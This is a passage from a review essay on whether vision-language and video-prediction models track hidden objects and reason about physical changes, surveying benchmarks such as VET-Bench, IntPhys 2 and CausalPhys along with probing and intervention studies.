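RecurrentVLM changes what each attention layer can look up. An ordinary layer keeps a cache, a searchable record of earlier frames, which it computes from its own input. RecurrentVLM recomputes that record from the layer's output each time it finishes two frames. If x is what a layer receives for a pair of frames, z is what it produces, and t is the number of the current pair, the ordinary layer computes

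zₜ = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

and the changed layer computes

zₜ = f(xₜ, z₁, z₂, …, zₜ₋₁)

The layer that computes the ball's position can now use its own previous result when the next swap arrives, so one layer is enough for all the updates, even though their number grows with the length of the video. The idea comes from *The Recurrent Transformer* (2026), a design for text that does this at every token. Ye and colleagues estimate that doing this for every token of a video would make training about 50 times slower.

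Adding depth by running the ordinary network twice over each video did not have the same effect. That network scored 57.4% on picture games with ten swaps and 42% on those with 50. RecurrentVLM, trained on picture games with at most 30 swaps, scored 99% at 50 swaps and 84% at 100.

Probes could read the ball's position from the model's fourth attention layer after all 100 swaps of a game, with an average accuracy of about 95%. A probe shows only that the information is there, so a second experiment tested whether the model uses it. Replacing the model's cache halfway through a game with the cache from a different game switched 98% of its answers to those of the other game. Copying only the part of the cache for the last two frames switched 83%, and copying the running memory of the other layers switched none.

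When the researchers turned off the new cache in just the fourth attention layer, the model was right about the ball only 37.7% of the time on swaps 31 to 50. This is strong evidence that its answers depend on a stored position that it keeps updating. The model needed all eight changed layers to learn the task, but afterwards it could do without the change in the top four.

The skill appeared suddenly, with accuracy on 50-swap games rising from 35% after 1,000 training steps to 86% after 1,500. Between those steps, the model began to apply the current swap to its previous answer. At step 1,000, 28% of its answers matched this rule, and by step 1,240, 92% did.

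This is close to the lasting record that advocates of explicit simulation consider necessary. The researchers built the path that carries the record forward and, during training, labelled the ball's position after every two frames, but they did not write the rule for a swap into the model. Without those labels, RecurrentVLM stayed at chance. Their absence probably explains why Liu and Lee had earlier seen no improvement when they trained a small VLM on 500 cup videos, with only the final answers, for 60 passes through the data.

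### Whether writing the position down counts as tracking

RecurrentVLM keeps the ball's position inside the network, whereas GPT-6 Sol in thinking mode presumably writes it down. A model that works through a written list of swaps is arguably solving a word puzzle rather than following an object. Gemini 3 Pro's answers on VET-Bench support this, since its reasoning was logically sound but the swaps it described hadn't happened.

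People also seem able to keep track of hidden objects without using words. The adults in Pailian and colleagues' game had to say two digits aloud during each trial, which makes it hard to rehearse the colours. The parrot's results are weaker evidence, because Griffin knows some colour words and the researchers couldn't rule out that it used them.

The written method may also work only because the game is so simple. The words "left", "middle" and "right" keep all the detail that Xie and Alanwar say words usually lose.

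On the other hand, written notes do the same job as RecurrentVLM's cache. The model reads its last result, applies the next swap and stores the new result. A person who keeps score of a card game on paper is still following the game. Written notes also have the advantage that other people can check them.

Tracking seems to depend on whether the model's record follows the video and its answer follows the record, wherever the model keeps that record. Testers could check whether the record follows the video by changing one swap in the video. They could check whether the answer follows the record by changing a written position halfway through the model's reasoning, much as Ye and colleagues swapped the caches. By this standard, Gemini 3 Pro's notes were not tracking, because they didn't follow the video.

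Writing notes can also help a model track objects in one kind of video but not another. Liu and Lee trained Molmo2, an open model that can already list an object's coordinates every half second, to write out this list before answering. Training on 300 text examples for about three minutes raised its VET-Bench score from chance to 91%. But in Ye and colleagues' tests, the model scored 33.6% on picture games, where cups jump from one place to another without visible movement.

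### Cups on a real table

The 2023 benchmark *Perception Test* includes cup games that people filmed on real tables. Liu and Lee found that many of these clips reveal the answer. Some cups are transparent or look different from the others, and a few videos continue until the player lifts the cups. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on the full set but only 36% on the 107 clips left after they removed those that reveal the answer.

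Newer models do much better on those 107 clips. *Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 68.2% for GPT-5.5 and 92.5% for GPT-6.1. The clips had been public for years, so GPT-6.1 might have memorised the answers. To check this, the researchers flipped the videos left to right, which changes many of the correct answers. GPT-6.1 scored 91.3% on the flipped clips and 92.2% on the originals. It also solved all 56 card games that the researchers had made and never released.

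This is good evidence that at least one current VLM can follow a hidden object through real shuffling. GPT-6.1 probably also does some of the tracking without writing it out, since it averaged 125 reasoning tokens per clip, compared with 2,740 for GPT-5.5. But 125 tokens are enough to list several swaps, so it may just write shorter notes.

Open models from eight families scored between 22% and 40% on VET-Bench, and those that Yang and colleagues tested on the real clips did little better than chance. Molmo2 with its written coordinates fell to 32.7% on those clips.

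Yang and colleagues also tried having a separate program do the tracking. The VLM only has to identify which cup the ball is under when it is covered, and the program then follows that cup. With Qwen3-VL-32B, this method solved every VET-Bench video but only 52.3% of the real clips, where hands cover the cups and the program loses some of them. It also lowered GPT-6.1's score on the real clips from 92.5% to 71.0%. A perfect score on computer-made videos is therefore weak evidence of performance on real ones, and all of the shell games in Ye and colleagues' tests were computer-made.

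### From cups to kitchens

Someone who learns to follow the cups in a shell game learns that a hidden object stays where it is until something moves it, and that it moves with its container. This principle applies well beyond the game. A model might learn the same principle, or it might learn only a rule for cups.

In a game, unlike in ordinary video, the viewer also knows from the start which object matters, and the ball's exact position was known at every moment during RecurrentVLM's training. In a kitchen video, dozens of objects go in and out of view, and nobody knows in advance which one a question will be about.

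GPT-6.1's results suggest that the skill doesn't carry over well. *TOC-Bench* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions about objects that disappear and reappear in 1,951 real videos, such as whether an object left the frame or something covered it. It excludes questions that models could answer from the text, a single frame or shuffled frames. People get 89.3% right, and guessing gets about 30%. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 gets 52.5%, or 57.7% when also given a written timeline of when each object was visible.

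The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because they get only 32 frames from videos averaging 29 seconds, and a brief disappearance can fall between two frames. But the timeline closes only a small part of the gap, so missing frames probably don't explain most of it.

*Long Time No See* (Ma, Ban and colleagues, 2026) tested memory for objects in real kitchens, using video from head-mounted cameras. The questions were about things the wearer had moved and could no longer see, such as a box of eggs. The best of nine VLMs got 42.2% of 9,000 questions right. Guessing would score 29.7%, and models given only the text scored up to 31.9%.

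The models did worst when asked when the object was last visible. Some of the wrong options were only one or two seconds from the right answer, so a model could fail this question and still identify where the object was. Questions about place, such as which counter, cupboard or appliance is nearest to where the object ended up, are better evidence about tracking.

Over longer periods, a model also has to recognise an object it saw days earlier. In *EgoWitness*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use about 324 hours of first-person video, some of it covering a whole week. Of the twelve VLMs they tested directly, none correctly answered more than 35% of the questions about who last saw an object.

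RecurrentVLM's design may not suit questions like these. Ye and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B with and without the new cache on the general questions in *Perception Test*. The version with the cache scored 76.7%, and the ordinary version scored 78.5%. The cache seemed to help with questions about the result of an action, but the largest gain, 5.8 points, comes from only 104 questions and could be chance. The score fell by 7.7 points on the 299 questions about the order of events. Ye and colleagues attribute this drop to the model keeping the latest state and overwriting the details of earlier moments.

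That tradeoff works well for a ball under a cup, because only the ball's current position matters. Someone looking for their keys often also needs the history, such as which coat they were wearing when they last had them. These models also trained on the benchmark's questions, so the result shows how the design performs on ordinary video, but not whether a rule learned from cups transfers. To test that, researchers could train a model only on shell games and then ask it about the eggs. They could also look for a representation of the hidden object in the network's internal activity, as *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) does for a model that learns from video.

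## Whether the hidden object is represented inside the model

Researchers look inside models because a model's answer doesn't reliably show what the model has worked out. The model may reach a right answer through learned associations, or give a wrong answer even though it holds the right information internally. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites research in which probes recovered the correct answer from a language model's internal activity when the model had written a false one.

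Most research on how networks represent hidden objects uses video-prediction models, not VLMs. These models learn by filling in missing parts of videos, and researchers can download many of them and examine every layer. But as Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, most can't take questions in words, so researchers have to test them in other ways.

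The results carry over to VLMs only in part. Both kinds of model begin by turning a video into lists of numbers, so the information a video model keeps at this step is a rough guide to what a VLM's language model has to work with. But a video-prediction model then predicts the hidden part of the video, while a VLM writes text, so a VLM could still answer correctly even if a video model's prediction leaves out a hidden object. For VLMs, the clearest internal evidence still comes from RecurrentVLM, whose answers changed when researchers replaced its stored record of the ball.

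### Measuring surprise

The usual test adapts violation of expectation, the method behind looking-time experiments with infants, by replacing looking time with prediction error. The network receives part of a video and predicts the rest, and its "surprise" is the difference between the prediction and the actual video. It passes if its surprise is higher for an impossible video than for a matching possible one. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the underlying assumption that a network whose predictions capture real physics will have lower surprise for possible events.

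*IntPhys* (2018) applied the method to computer-made videos in which an object may vanish, change shape or jump to a place it could not have reached, often behind a screen. In the same study, 540 people rated how plausible the videos were. Both the people and the models of the time made more mistakes when the impossible event happened out of view.

Newer networks did much better. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) found in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* that a network can pass such tests if it learns to predict an abstract summary of the missing part of a video, as LeCun advocates. Meta's V-JEPA is the best-known network of this kind. The networks in the study that predicted pixels did worse.

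*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) then made the test harder by using more realistic scenes and moving cameras. It groups videos in fours. In one group, a ball rolls down a path that either has a brick obstacle on it or doesn't. The ball should change course when the obstacle is there and roll straight on when it isn't, and the two impossible videos swap these movements. Because each movement is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, a network that simply finds one movement harder to predict gains nothing.

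The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50%.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4 |
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos-4B, which predicts video piece by piece | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a VLM | 56.4 | 55.6 |

V-JEPA had nearly solved the first benchmark but scored close to chance on the second. The scores are also on the high side, because Bordes and colleagues report each model's best result from several runs. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (October 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys 2 with six settings and reported scores between 52.8% and 54.0%. The VLM score comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of four VLMs from 2024 and 2025, and is weak evidence about the VLMs of late 2026.

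### What prediction error responds to

Even a good score would be hard to interpret, because prediction error depends on more than physics. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping there is physically possible only with the platform, and falling further is possible only with the opening.

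V-JEPA 2's error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, whether or not stopping was physically possible. Someone who tested it only over the opening would conclude that it understood support, but on the platform its error was lower for a ball that fell through solid matter than for one that came to rest.

Hristov and colleagues also tried to use the error to detect impossible videos. They chose a threshold on separate scenes and classified every video with an error above it as impossible. This was right for 80.7% of the videos with the opening but only 27.1% of those with the platform, and it wrongly flagged about 69% of all the possible videos. In another experiment, they replaced short stretches of video with a single repeated frame, and the error usually went up. A measure of physical surprise should have gone down or stayed low, because nothing impossible happens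 in a still picture.

Magic tricks gave a similar result. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* compared V-JEPA 2's error during filmed tricks with the moments that human viewers had rated as surprising. The error rose and fell with the amount of movement on screen, not with the viewers' surprise. This could mean that the network's predictions did not favor any particular outcome, or that the error was the wrong thing to measure. The paper therefore introduces a test that compares the network's prediction for a hidden region with the two things that could be there.

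### Two worlds that differ only where the view is blocked

V-JEPA 2 has an encoder, which turns each patch of video into a list of numbers, and a predictor, which uses the lists for the visible patches to estimate the lists for the hidden ones.

The test starts with a computer-generated scene in which a ball moves along a row at constant speed, sometimes with rectangles drifting above it. At a certain moment, the ball either continues or vanishes. The two versions are identical until then, and afterwards differ only in a band along the ball's path. The researchers remove this band from the network's input from that moment on, so the visible evidence is the same in both versions.

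The predictor then estimates the lists for the missing band. The researchers also give the encoder the full video of each world, one with the ball and one without, and check which world's lists the prediction is closer to. They do this for each time slot of two frames (0.27 seconds) in 60 scenes. The score is the share of scenes in which the prediction is closer to the world with the ball, and the researchers call this the network's belief that the ball is still there.

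A share hides how close each decision was, so they also calculate a signed distance:

e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖

Here ẑ is the prediction, z_present and z_absent are the encoder's lists for the two worlds, and ‖ ‖ is the sum of the absolute differences between two lists. In an invented example, the two worlds are 10 units apart, and the prediction is 12 units from the world without the ball and 11 from the world with it, so e = (12 − 11) / 10 = 0.1. A positive e means the prediction is closer to the world with the ball. A perfect prediction of that world would give 1, and a perfect prediction of the empty one would give −1.

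V-JEPA 2 comes in three sizes, ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g, from smallest to largest. With the rest of the picture in view, ViT-H scored 0.92 in the first slot after the ball disappeared and 0.00 in the next, 0.27 seconds later. The other two sizes also stopped predicting the ball within one slot. ViT-H did better when the ball had stopped moving before it disappeared, but from about half a second on, its predictions included the ball in only 41% of scenes on average. Copying the last visible picture into the gap would have scored 97% or more.

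The change inside the network was smaller than the drop from 0.92 to 0.00 suggests. The signed distance went from +0.014 to −0.030, a small change that happened to cross zero. For scenes drawn without a ball, it was −0.094 in the second slot. So the prediction still carried a trace of the ball until the end of the 3.5-second test, but the trace was too weak for the prediction to resemble a scene with a ball.

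The result also depends on how much of the rest of the picture the network receives. During training, about 90% of each video was missing. When the researchers removed a random 90% of the surroundings as well, ViT-H kept the ball for 1.1 seconds, though the other two sizes still lost it. The researchers hypothesize that a predictor with plenty of visible background fills the gap with more background, and uses the past only when it has little else to go on. The other two sizes' failure is a reason to be careful with this explanation.

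### The encoder keeps what the predictor drops

To test whether the predictor failed because the encoder had not registered the ball, the researchers trained a simple probe on the encoder's outputs. The probe detected the ball with an accuracy of 1.00, even when the ball was only a few pixels wide, so poor vision was not the cause. But these outputs came from the full videos, in which the ball was visible, so the result does not show whether the model represents the ball when it is hidden.

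A second experiment gives better evidence about hidden objects. An opaque box closed over the ball and moved on, and a probe used the encoder's lists for the box to predict whether the ball was inside. The probe was correct 91% to 100% of the time for 3.5 seconds, although nothing on the outside of the box showed whether it held the ball. The encoder processes a whole stretch of video at once, including the moments before the box closed, so it can connect the closed box with the ball that went in. It doesn't have to carry information about the ball from one stretch to the next, and this experiment doesn't show that it could.

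The network predicted a ball inside the box in 5% of scenes when the box opened after half a second, and in none when it opened after two seconds. The network contained information about the hidden ball, but its predictions hardly used it. People who think models have abilities that their outputs don't show would expect this kind of failure.

Other designs also did poorly with moving containers. Cosmos still predicted a ball in a box that had stayed in one place for one or two seconds, but not in a box that had moved. VideoMAE, an earlier version of the pixel-predicting model in the table, kept track of even a large hidden ball for only 0.3 seconds.

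With real hands, the encoder itself lost the object. In videos of people closing their hands, edited to add a coin, a probe detected the coin with 75% to 89% accuracy while the palm was open, but only 56% to 59% after the hand closed, where chance was 50%. All the evidence about boxes comes from simple computer-generated scenes, and this result suggests that it may not hold for ordinary video.

### Teaching a network that things stay in boxes

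The researchers then briefly trained ViT-H's predictor further, for 3,000 steps, on computer-generated scenes in which a ball enters a box and the box later opens. The predictor had to fill in the inside of the open box. Its score for a ball in a moving box rose from 0.05 to 1.00, while its score for boxes that had never held a ball stayed at 0.00. The score for a ball was between 0.85 and 0.97 when the background was real video, which the training had not included.

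The predictor learned this apparent object permanence as a fixed expectation. In the first test, where the ball moved along a row, the researchers showed the trained predictor the end of the video, where the ball was gone. For most of the gap before that, it still predicted that the ball was there in 65% to 100% of scenes. A different version of the network, trained on natural video with parts missing, revised its prediction when given the same evidence.

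The score on the original IntPhys rose from 84.2% to 93.3% after training with boxes, which seems to confirm that the network had learned about hidden objects. To check this, the researchers trained more copies of ViT-H on similar scenes with something missing.

| Extra training | Expects the ball in a closed box | IntPhys |
|---|---|---|
| None | at most 17% of scenes | 84.2% |
| Scenes with boxes, filling in the inside of the box | 100% | 93.3% |
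| The same scenes, without filling in the box | at most 30% | 94.3% |
| Scenes in which nothing moves | at most 30% | 93.8% |
| Scenes in which objects jump to random places | at most 30% | 88.7% |

Two of the three copies that never learned about boxes gained slightly more than the copy that did. Even training on objects that jumped about at random, the opposite of permanence, produced almost half of the largest gain. Some of the improvement must therefore come from getting used to computer-made videos. The order of the copies also changed when the researchers calculated the IntPhys score a second way. So a higher IntPhys score is weak evidence that a network has learned to keep track of hidden objects.

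The coin experiments support the same conclusion. After training on videos in which a hand either held a coin or had never held one, the predictor still predicted a coin when someone had taken it away before the hand closed. It had learned that a hand seen with a coin will still have one when it reopens, which was true in every training video. The researchers then added videos with the coin removed and trained the encoder as well. The network then answered correctly in all three situations, but it was tested on only eight new videos. Its IntPhys score fell to about 29%, well below chance.

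### Reading physics from video generators

Video generators, which usually work from a written description, often show objects vanishing or passing through one another. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, asked whether these programs nevertheless represent physics internally. They studied diffusion models, which make a video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

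They studied what such a model does with a real video by running the process backwards, from the finished video to noise, and recording each layer's activity. They then trained linear probes, which can only add up the recorded numbers with fixed weights, to tell possible videos from impossible ones in IntPhys and InfLevel, a similar benchmark that includes gravity.

The probes were right 81.3% of the time for the generator WAN-1.3B and 71.4% for V-JEPA 2 ViT-L. All three generators in the study beat all four networks built to represent video. These scores are averages over every category in the two benchmarks, including object permanence and gravity, so the ten-point lead can't be attributed to either one.

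The generators' lead over V-JEPA 2 probably also depends on averaging accuracy over all the layers of each network, as Esmati and colleagues did. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, found that linear probes of V-JEPA 2 score close to chance on IntPhys for the first third of its layers, then jump to between 85% and 95%. If a third of the layers scored 50% and the rest 85%, the average would be 73%, close to the figure Esmati and colleagues report. The generators also have weak early layers, but apparently fewer of them. WAN's best layer reached 88.9%, so comparing the best layers might show hardly any difference.

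The generators' lead also disappeared on harder videos. On IntPhys 2, probes scored roughly 55% to 68% for every network that Esmati and colleagues tested, and the generators did about as well as the others.

The ranking can reverse with a different probe. Punzo and colleagues compared the video generator LTX-Video with several versions of V-JEPA and VideoMAE. They counted a group of four IntPhys 2 videos as correct only if both possible videos scored higher than both impossible ones, which happens by chance one time in six. With linear probes, LTX-Video scored 49.7%, near the top. With a more flexible probe that could follow changes over time, the best VideoMAE scored 73.9% and the best V-JEPA 66.0%, while LTX-Video scored 48.4%. Repeated runs varied by up to 12 points, so the exact order is uncertain, but LTX-Video did not lead under this probe.

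These studies don't necessarily contradict the finding that V-JEPA 2 loses track of a hidden ball within 0.27 seconds, because the tests measure different things. The probes use the complete video, so the network can compare frames from before the screen blocked the view with frames from after it lifted. It can detect that a ball is missing without having predicted the ball's presence at any moment in between. The two-world test covers those moments. It also tests V-JEPA 2's predictor, while the probes use the output of the encoder, which did well in the two-world experiments too.

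### When a probe finds nothing

Esmati and colleagues also claimed that the generators build up this knowledge themselves. A generator works on a compressed version of the video, and a linear probe on that version scored 50%, no better than guessing. They concluded that the information was absent from the input.

Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, showed that this doesn't follow. The probe had received an average over the whole compressed video, which is the same whatever order the frames are in. Ghorbani instead measured how much each part of the compressed picture changed from one frame to the next, ignoring the direction of the change. If a spot brightens by 3 and later darkens by 3, the changes add up to zero, but their sizes add up to 6. A linear probe on these sizes picked the physically possible video from an IntPhys pair 78%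 of the time.

A network can't hold more information about a video than it received, but it can make the information easier to read. The generators probably do this. When Ghorbani's best probe had to judge one video at a time, it was right only 62% of the time, compared with 81% for WAN's layers. (The second figure includes InfLevel, so the two are not strictly comparable.)

Esmati and colleagues describe generators as models that know more than they show. Ghorbani tested this on programs that generate human movement, where the physics of the result follows exactly from the positions of the joints. Such a program has a draft of the final movement at every step. The layers seemed to contain more information than the draft when Ghorbani compared a trained probe of the layers with a simple reading of the draft. But once Ghorbani trained an equally good probe on the draft, adding a layer improved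 predictions of balance and flight by at most 0.01, on scales where 1 is perfect. The one clear exception was how fast a jumping figure would fall. The layers held extra information about this early on, but it had almost disappeared by 60% of the way through. A gap between what a model's layers contain and what it shows can therefore come from probing one more carefully than the other.

### When a probe finds something

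A high probe score can also mislead, because the probe is itself trained and, with enough capacity, can learn part of the task. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, warns that a complex probe may pick out features that the network doesn't use. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) mentions an experiment in which researchers gave words meaningless labels, and the probes often learned those well too.

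A larger probe doesn't always give a better result. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026) reports how well probes can read another hidden quantity, the force in a video. For V-JEPA, the correlation rose from 0.37 with a simple probe to 0.44 with a probe of 4.3 million parameters, but for some other networks the larger probe did worse than the simple one. These networks probably represent force only weakly, at least in any form that this kind of probe could find.

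Two probes of the same activity can also disagree. When V-JEPA 2's predictor filled in a box that had closed over a ball, a probe trained to detect balls in the encoder's output found one in 2% of scenes. A new probe, trained on the predictor's own output, distinguished scenes with a ball in the box from scenes without one at least 99% of the time. The ball affected the predictor's output, but did not appear there as a ball in the box. Reporting only the second result would suggest that the predictor had kept track of the ball.

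As with RecurrentVLM, finding a fact with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how information can be left over from earlier processing and play no part in later processing. In amnesic probing, researchers test whether a network uses a property by removing it from the network's activity and checking whether the network's behaviour changes.

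Joseph and colleagues ran a similar experiment on V-JEPA 2. About a third of the way through the network, where probes start to work, some of its attention connects patches that are close together in space and time. When they suppressed the connections between moments close in time, accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, while accuracy at recognising objects in still images fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%. This is good evidence that the network needs these connections to tell possible events from impossible ones. But the classifications still came from a probe, so the experiment shows where the information comes from but not what the network does with it.

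Esmati and colleagues disturbed WAN's 30 layers one at a time while it generated videos. Plausibility was easiest to read around layer 22, but disturbing layers 3 to 5 did the most harm, partly because damage to an early layer affects every later one. Even so, the layer where a fact is easiest to read may not be the layer where it matters most.

These experiments also bear on whether networks contain anything like the physics engine that Battaglia and colleagues attribute to people. An engine would store an object's direction of movement once and use it for every question, including whether an event is possible. Joseph and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 represents direction and possibility almost separately, with an overlap of only 7% to 13%. Changing one component of the network had almost no effect on the direction that a probe read from it, so they had to adjust dozens together. They take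 this as evidence for many task-specific representations instead of one compact set of physical facts. Their evidence comes from networks that learn by filling in missing parts of videos, and a VLM's language model might organise the same information differently.

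## Predicting what would happen if something changed

A system with anything like a physics engine could simulate a change to a scene and answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals, such as what would fall if someone pulled out the bottom box. Researchers can test a VLM for this ability without looking inside it, by asking about such changes and comparing the accuracy of its answers with the accuracy of its descriptions of the same scene.

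### Block towers and colliding balls

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues made this comparison with five models from 2024 or earlier. They showed the models 100 photographs of real wooden towers, two to four blocks high, and asked whether each tower was stable. Only GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus did better than guessing, and Claude's margin over guessing was small enough to be luck. People were right 65.6% of the time, so these towers are hard to judge by eye.

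In a second test, models saw computer-drawn towers of 6 to 19 blocks and estimated how many blocks would fall if someone removed a particular one. GPT-4V and Fuyu-8B, a small open model, came close to people's scores. But no model could count the blocks reliably, and even the best was off by more than one on average. When the models rated how responsible a given block was for keeping the others up, all except GPT-4V gave the same rating for every tower. A model can estimate the number of falling blocks roughly right by naming a typical number, so the scores close to people's are weak evidence that the models simulate the fall.

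The third test used drawings of the colliding balls from Gerstenberg's work. The models rated how far they agreed that ball B would have gone through the gate if ball A had not been there. GPT-4V answered 100 every time. Fuyu-8B came closest to people's ratings, explaining 18.5% of their variation, compared with 69.8% for an individual person. But Fuyu-8B had called the white background of these drawings pink every time, probably because the question mentioned a pink gate. It is unlikely to have simulated the balls, and may instead have used some feature of the arrows that correlates with people's answers.

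### Fluent prose and bare chains

These tests had few questions and simple pictures. Hoang and Hasan built a larger benchmark from everyday photographs, such as the beach scene with the umbrellas. It has 49,500 questions about 5,500 photographs, with three questions per photograph at each of Pearl's three levels. They used 500 of the photographs for testing. GPT-4o wrote the questions, the reference answers and the reference causal chains.

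Each model went through the questions twice. The first time, it answered in ordinary prose. The second time, for questions about interventions and counterfactuals, it had to write a chain with arrows before the prose. An intervention chain needed at least one arrow and a counterfactual chain at least two. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored the prose and the chains out of 10. The gap between them is

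gap = (T − C) / T

where T is the average score for prose in the first run and C is the average score for chains in the second. CogVLM2 scored 8.11 for prose and 1.37 for chains on counterfactual questions, so its gap was (8.11 − 1.37) / 8.11 = 0.83. Seven of the eight models had an average gap of at least 0.5.

The table shows the counterfactual scores of the four models for which Hoang and Hasan also report how often the output followed the required format.

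| Model | Prose | Chain | Outputs in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 7.94 | 7.61 | 89.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.68 | 2.05 | 10.9% |
| CogVLM2 | 8.11 | 1.37 | 1.6% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 6.92 | 1.32 | 9.0% |

The three models with low chain scores rarely wrote a chain. CogVLM2 skipped the chain and wrote prose 81% of the time, and LLaVA-RLHF returned nothing 76% of the time. So for these models, the gap mostly measures whether they followed an unusual instruction.

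Hoang and Hasan offer some evidence against this reading. When they let four models write a list separated by commas instead of arrows, MiniGPT-4's gap grew from 0.70 to 0.99. But a bare list is also an unusual request, and they accept that they can't fully separate a problem with format from a problem with causes. When the models wrote the prose first and the chain second, Qwen-VL-Chat's gap fell from 0.50 to 0.14, so that model could list the causes once it had explained them.

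After training on 45,000 examples that included chains, MiniGPT-4's chain score on counterfactual questions fell from 2.05 to 0.54. Training on the same examples without the chains lowered it to 0.53. These results are odd because training usually teaches a model to copy a format even when it gets the content wrong. Something may have gone wrong with the training.

Most of the eight models were old by the time the paper appeared in 2026. Of two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 8.46 for chains and had a gap of about zero. Qwen3-VL had a gap of 0.31. So at least one model from 2025 can write simple chains about as well as it writes prose. That doesn't prove it reasons about the scene, because it could write the umbrella chain from general knowledge.

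The format of a test can also make models look more capable than they are. Hoang and Hasan point to another benchmark on which models picked a valid chain from a list of candidates up to 68% of the time. A model can often choose correctly by rejecting the options that sound wrong, which doesn't help it when it has to write the chain itself.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) keeps multiple-choice questions but also scores the explanations. Its benchmark, CausalPhys, has 3,062 questions in 16 subsets, on topics such as collisions, pouring, mirrors and tools. For each question, an annotator drew a causal graph whose nodes are objects, their attributes and events, and whose arrows run from causes to effects. One question asks whether two identical vases would fit inside each other. Its graph shows that the vase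 has a narrow opening and a wider body, so they would not fit.

Models had to explain their reasoning and then choose an option. A language model checked the share of the graph's nodes that each explanation mentioned, and the share of the graph's arrows that it stated as causal relations. The eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, chose the right answer 34% to 59% of the time. They mentioned 49% to 70% of the nodes but stated only 17% to 31% of the arrows. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the things in a scene but can't connect them.

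The arrow score is harsh, though, because the judge counts a relation only if the explanation states it outright, and a good short explanation leaves most links unsaid. "The screws have cross-shaped heads, so use a Phillips screwdriver" is a good reason even if the annotator drew many more arrows. Tang and colleagues report no human score, so it is unclear how many arrows a person's explanation would contain.

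The models did worst on mirrors and on questions about how a scene would look from another viewpoint. Most scored below 40% on these, which Tang and colleagues call near chance. Guessing among four options would score 25% on average, with a standard error of about 2.7 points on the 252 mirror questions. A model that scored 30% could be guessing, but one that scored close to 40% almost certainly wasn't.

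One mirror question shows that an answer may not reveal the reasoning behind it. A photograph shows computer monitors reflected in a mirror, and the task is to say where the monitors are relative to the camera. The correct answer is behind it and to the left. In a mirror that faces the viewer, things on the viewer's left appear on the left, so the monitors' reflection should be there too.

- GPT-4o placed the reflection on the left, but then reasoned that mirrors swap sides and answered "back right".
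- Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed the reflection on the right and didn't swap sides, so it also answered "back right".
- Gemini 2.5 Flash placed the reflection on the right and swapped sides. Its two mistakes cancelled out, and it answered "back left".

The only model to get the question right had misread the picture and used a wrong rule about mirrors. GPT-4o got it wrong because it used a wrong rule, and Claude because it misread the picture.

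Tang and colleagues make the broader claim that apparent successes in tasks like predicting trajectories often come from spurious patterns, such as which objects are present. They don't test this by changing those objects. Their main evidence comes from training Qwen2-VL-7B on 90% of the questions and testing it on the rest. All figures are percentages.

| Extra training | Right answers | Nodes mentioned | Arrows stated |
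|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Answers only | 67.6 | 32.5 | 9.1 |
| Answers with free explanations | 65.7 | 42.8 | 20.8 |
| Answers with explanations written from the graphs | 70.7 | 59.7 | 25.5 |

Training on answers alone made the model's answers more accurate but its explanations much worse. The model may have learned to guess better, for example by picking up regularities in the questions, which Brown and colleagues showed a model can do without any images. But training on one-letter answers also leaves a model less practised at writing explanations, so these could get worse even if its grasp of the scenes had not changed.

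Training on explanations from the graphs gave the highest scores, but it beat training on answers alone by only nine of the 297 test questions. The model trained on explanations also improved from 58.3% to 62.3% on a separate physics benchmark, which is some evidence that it learned more than the quirks of CausalPhys. However, that comparison leaves out the model trained on answers alone, which might have improved just as much.

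### When the amount changes and when it doesn't

Minimal pairs give better evidence about shortcuts because they change the fact being tested. For the conservation tests in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Yijiang Li and colleagues (2026) filmed 192 videos in which a quantity stays the same although it looks different, and 192 matching videos in which it really changes. In one video, someone spreads out a row of coins, and in its partner someone also adds a coin. Other pairs involve moving straws, pouring liquid between glasses and reshaping playdough. The model always chooses from three answers: the two amounts are the same, the first is larger, or the second is larger.

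Luo and colleagues tested 112 VLMs. The models' average accuracy ranged from about 20% to 69%. Guessing would score 33.3%, and six people scored 98%. Models that did better when the amount stayed the same tended to do worse when it changed. When models got credit only for answering correctly on both videos in a pair, 82 of the 112 scored below 10%.

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 33.3% on pairs. A model that guessed on each video would get both right only 1/3 × 1/3 = 11% of the time, not the 33.3% that Luo and colleagues call the chance level. These three models therefore scored at least three times as high as guessing would, so the "cannot" in the paper's title is too strong for them, though it is fair for most of the others.

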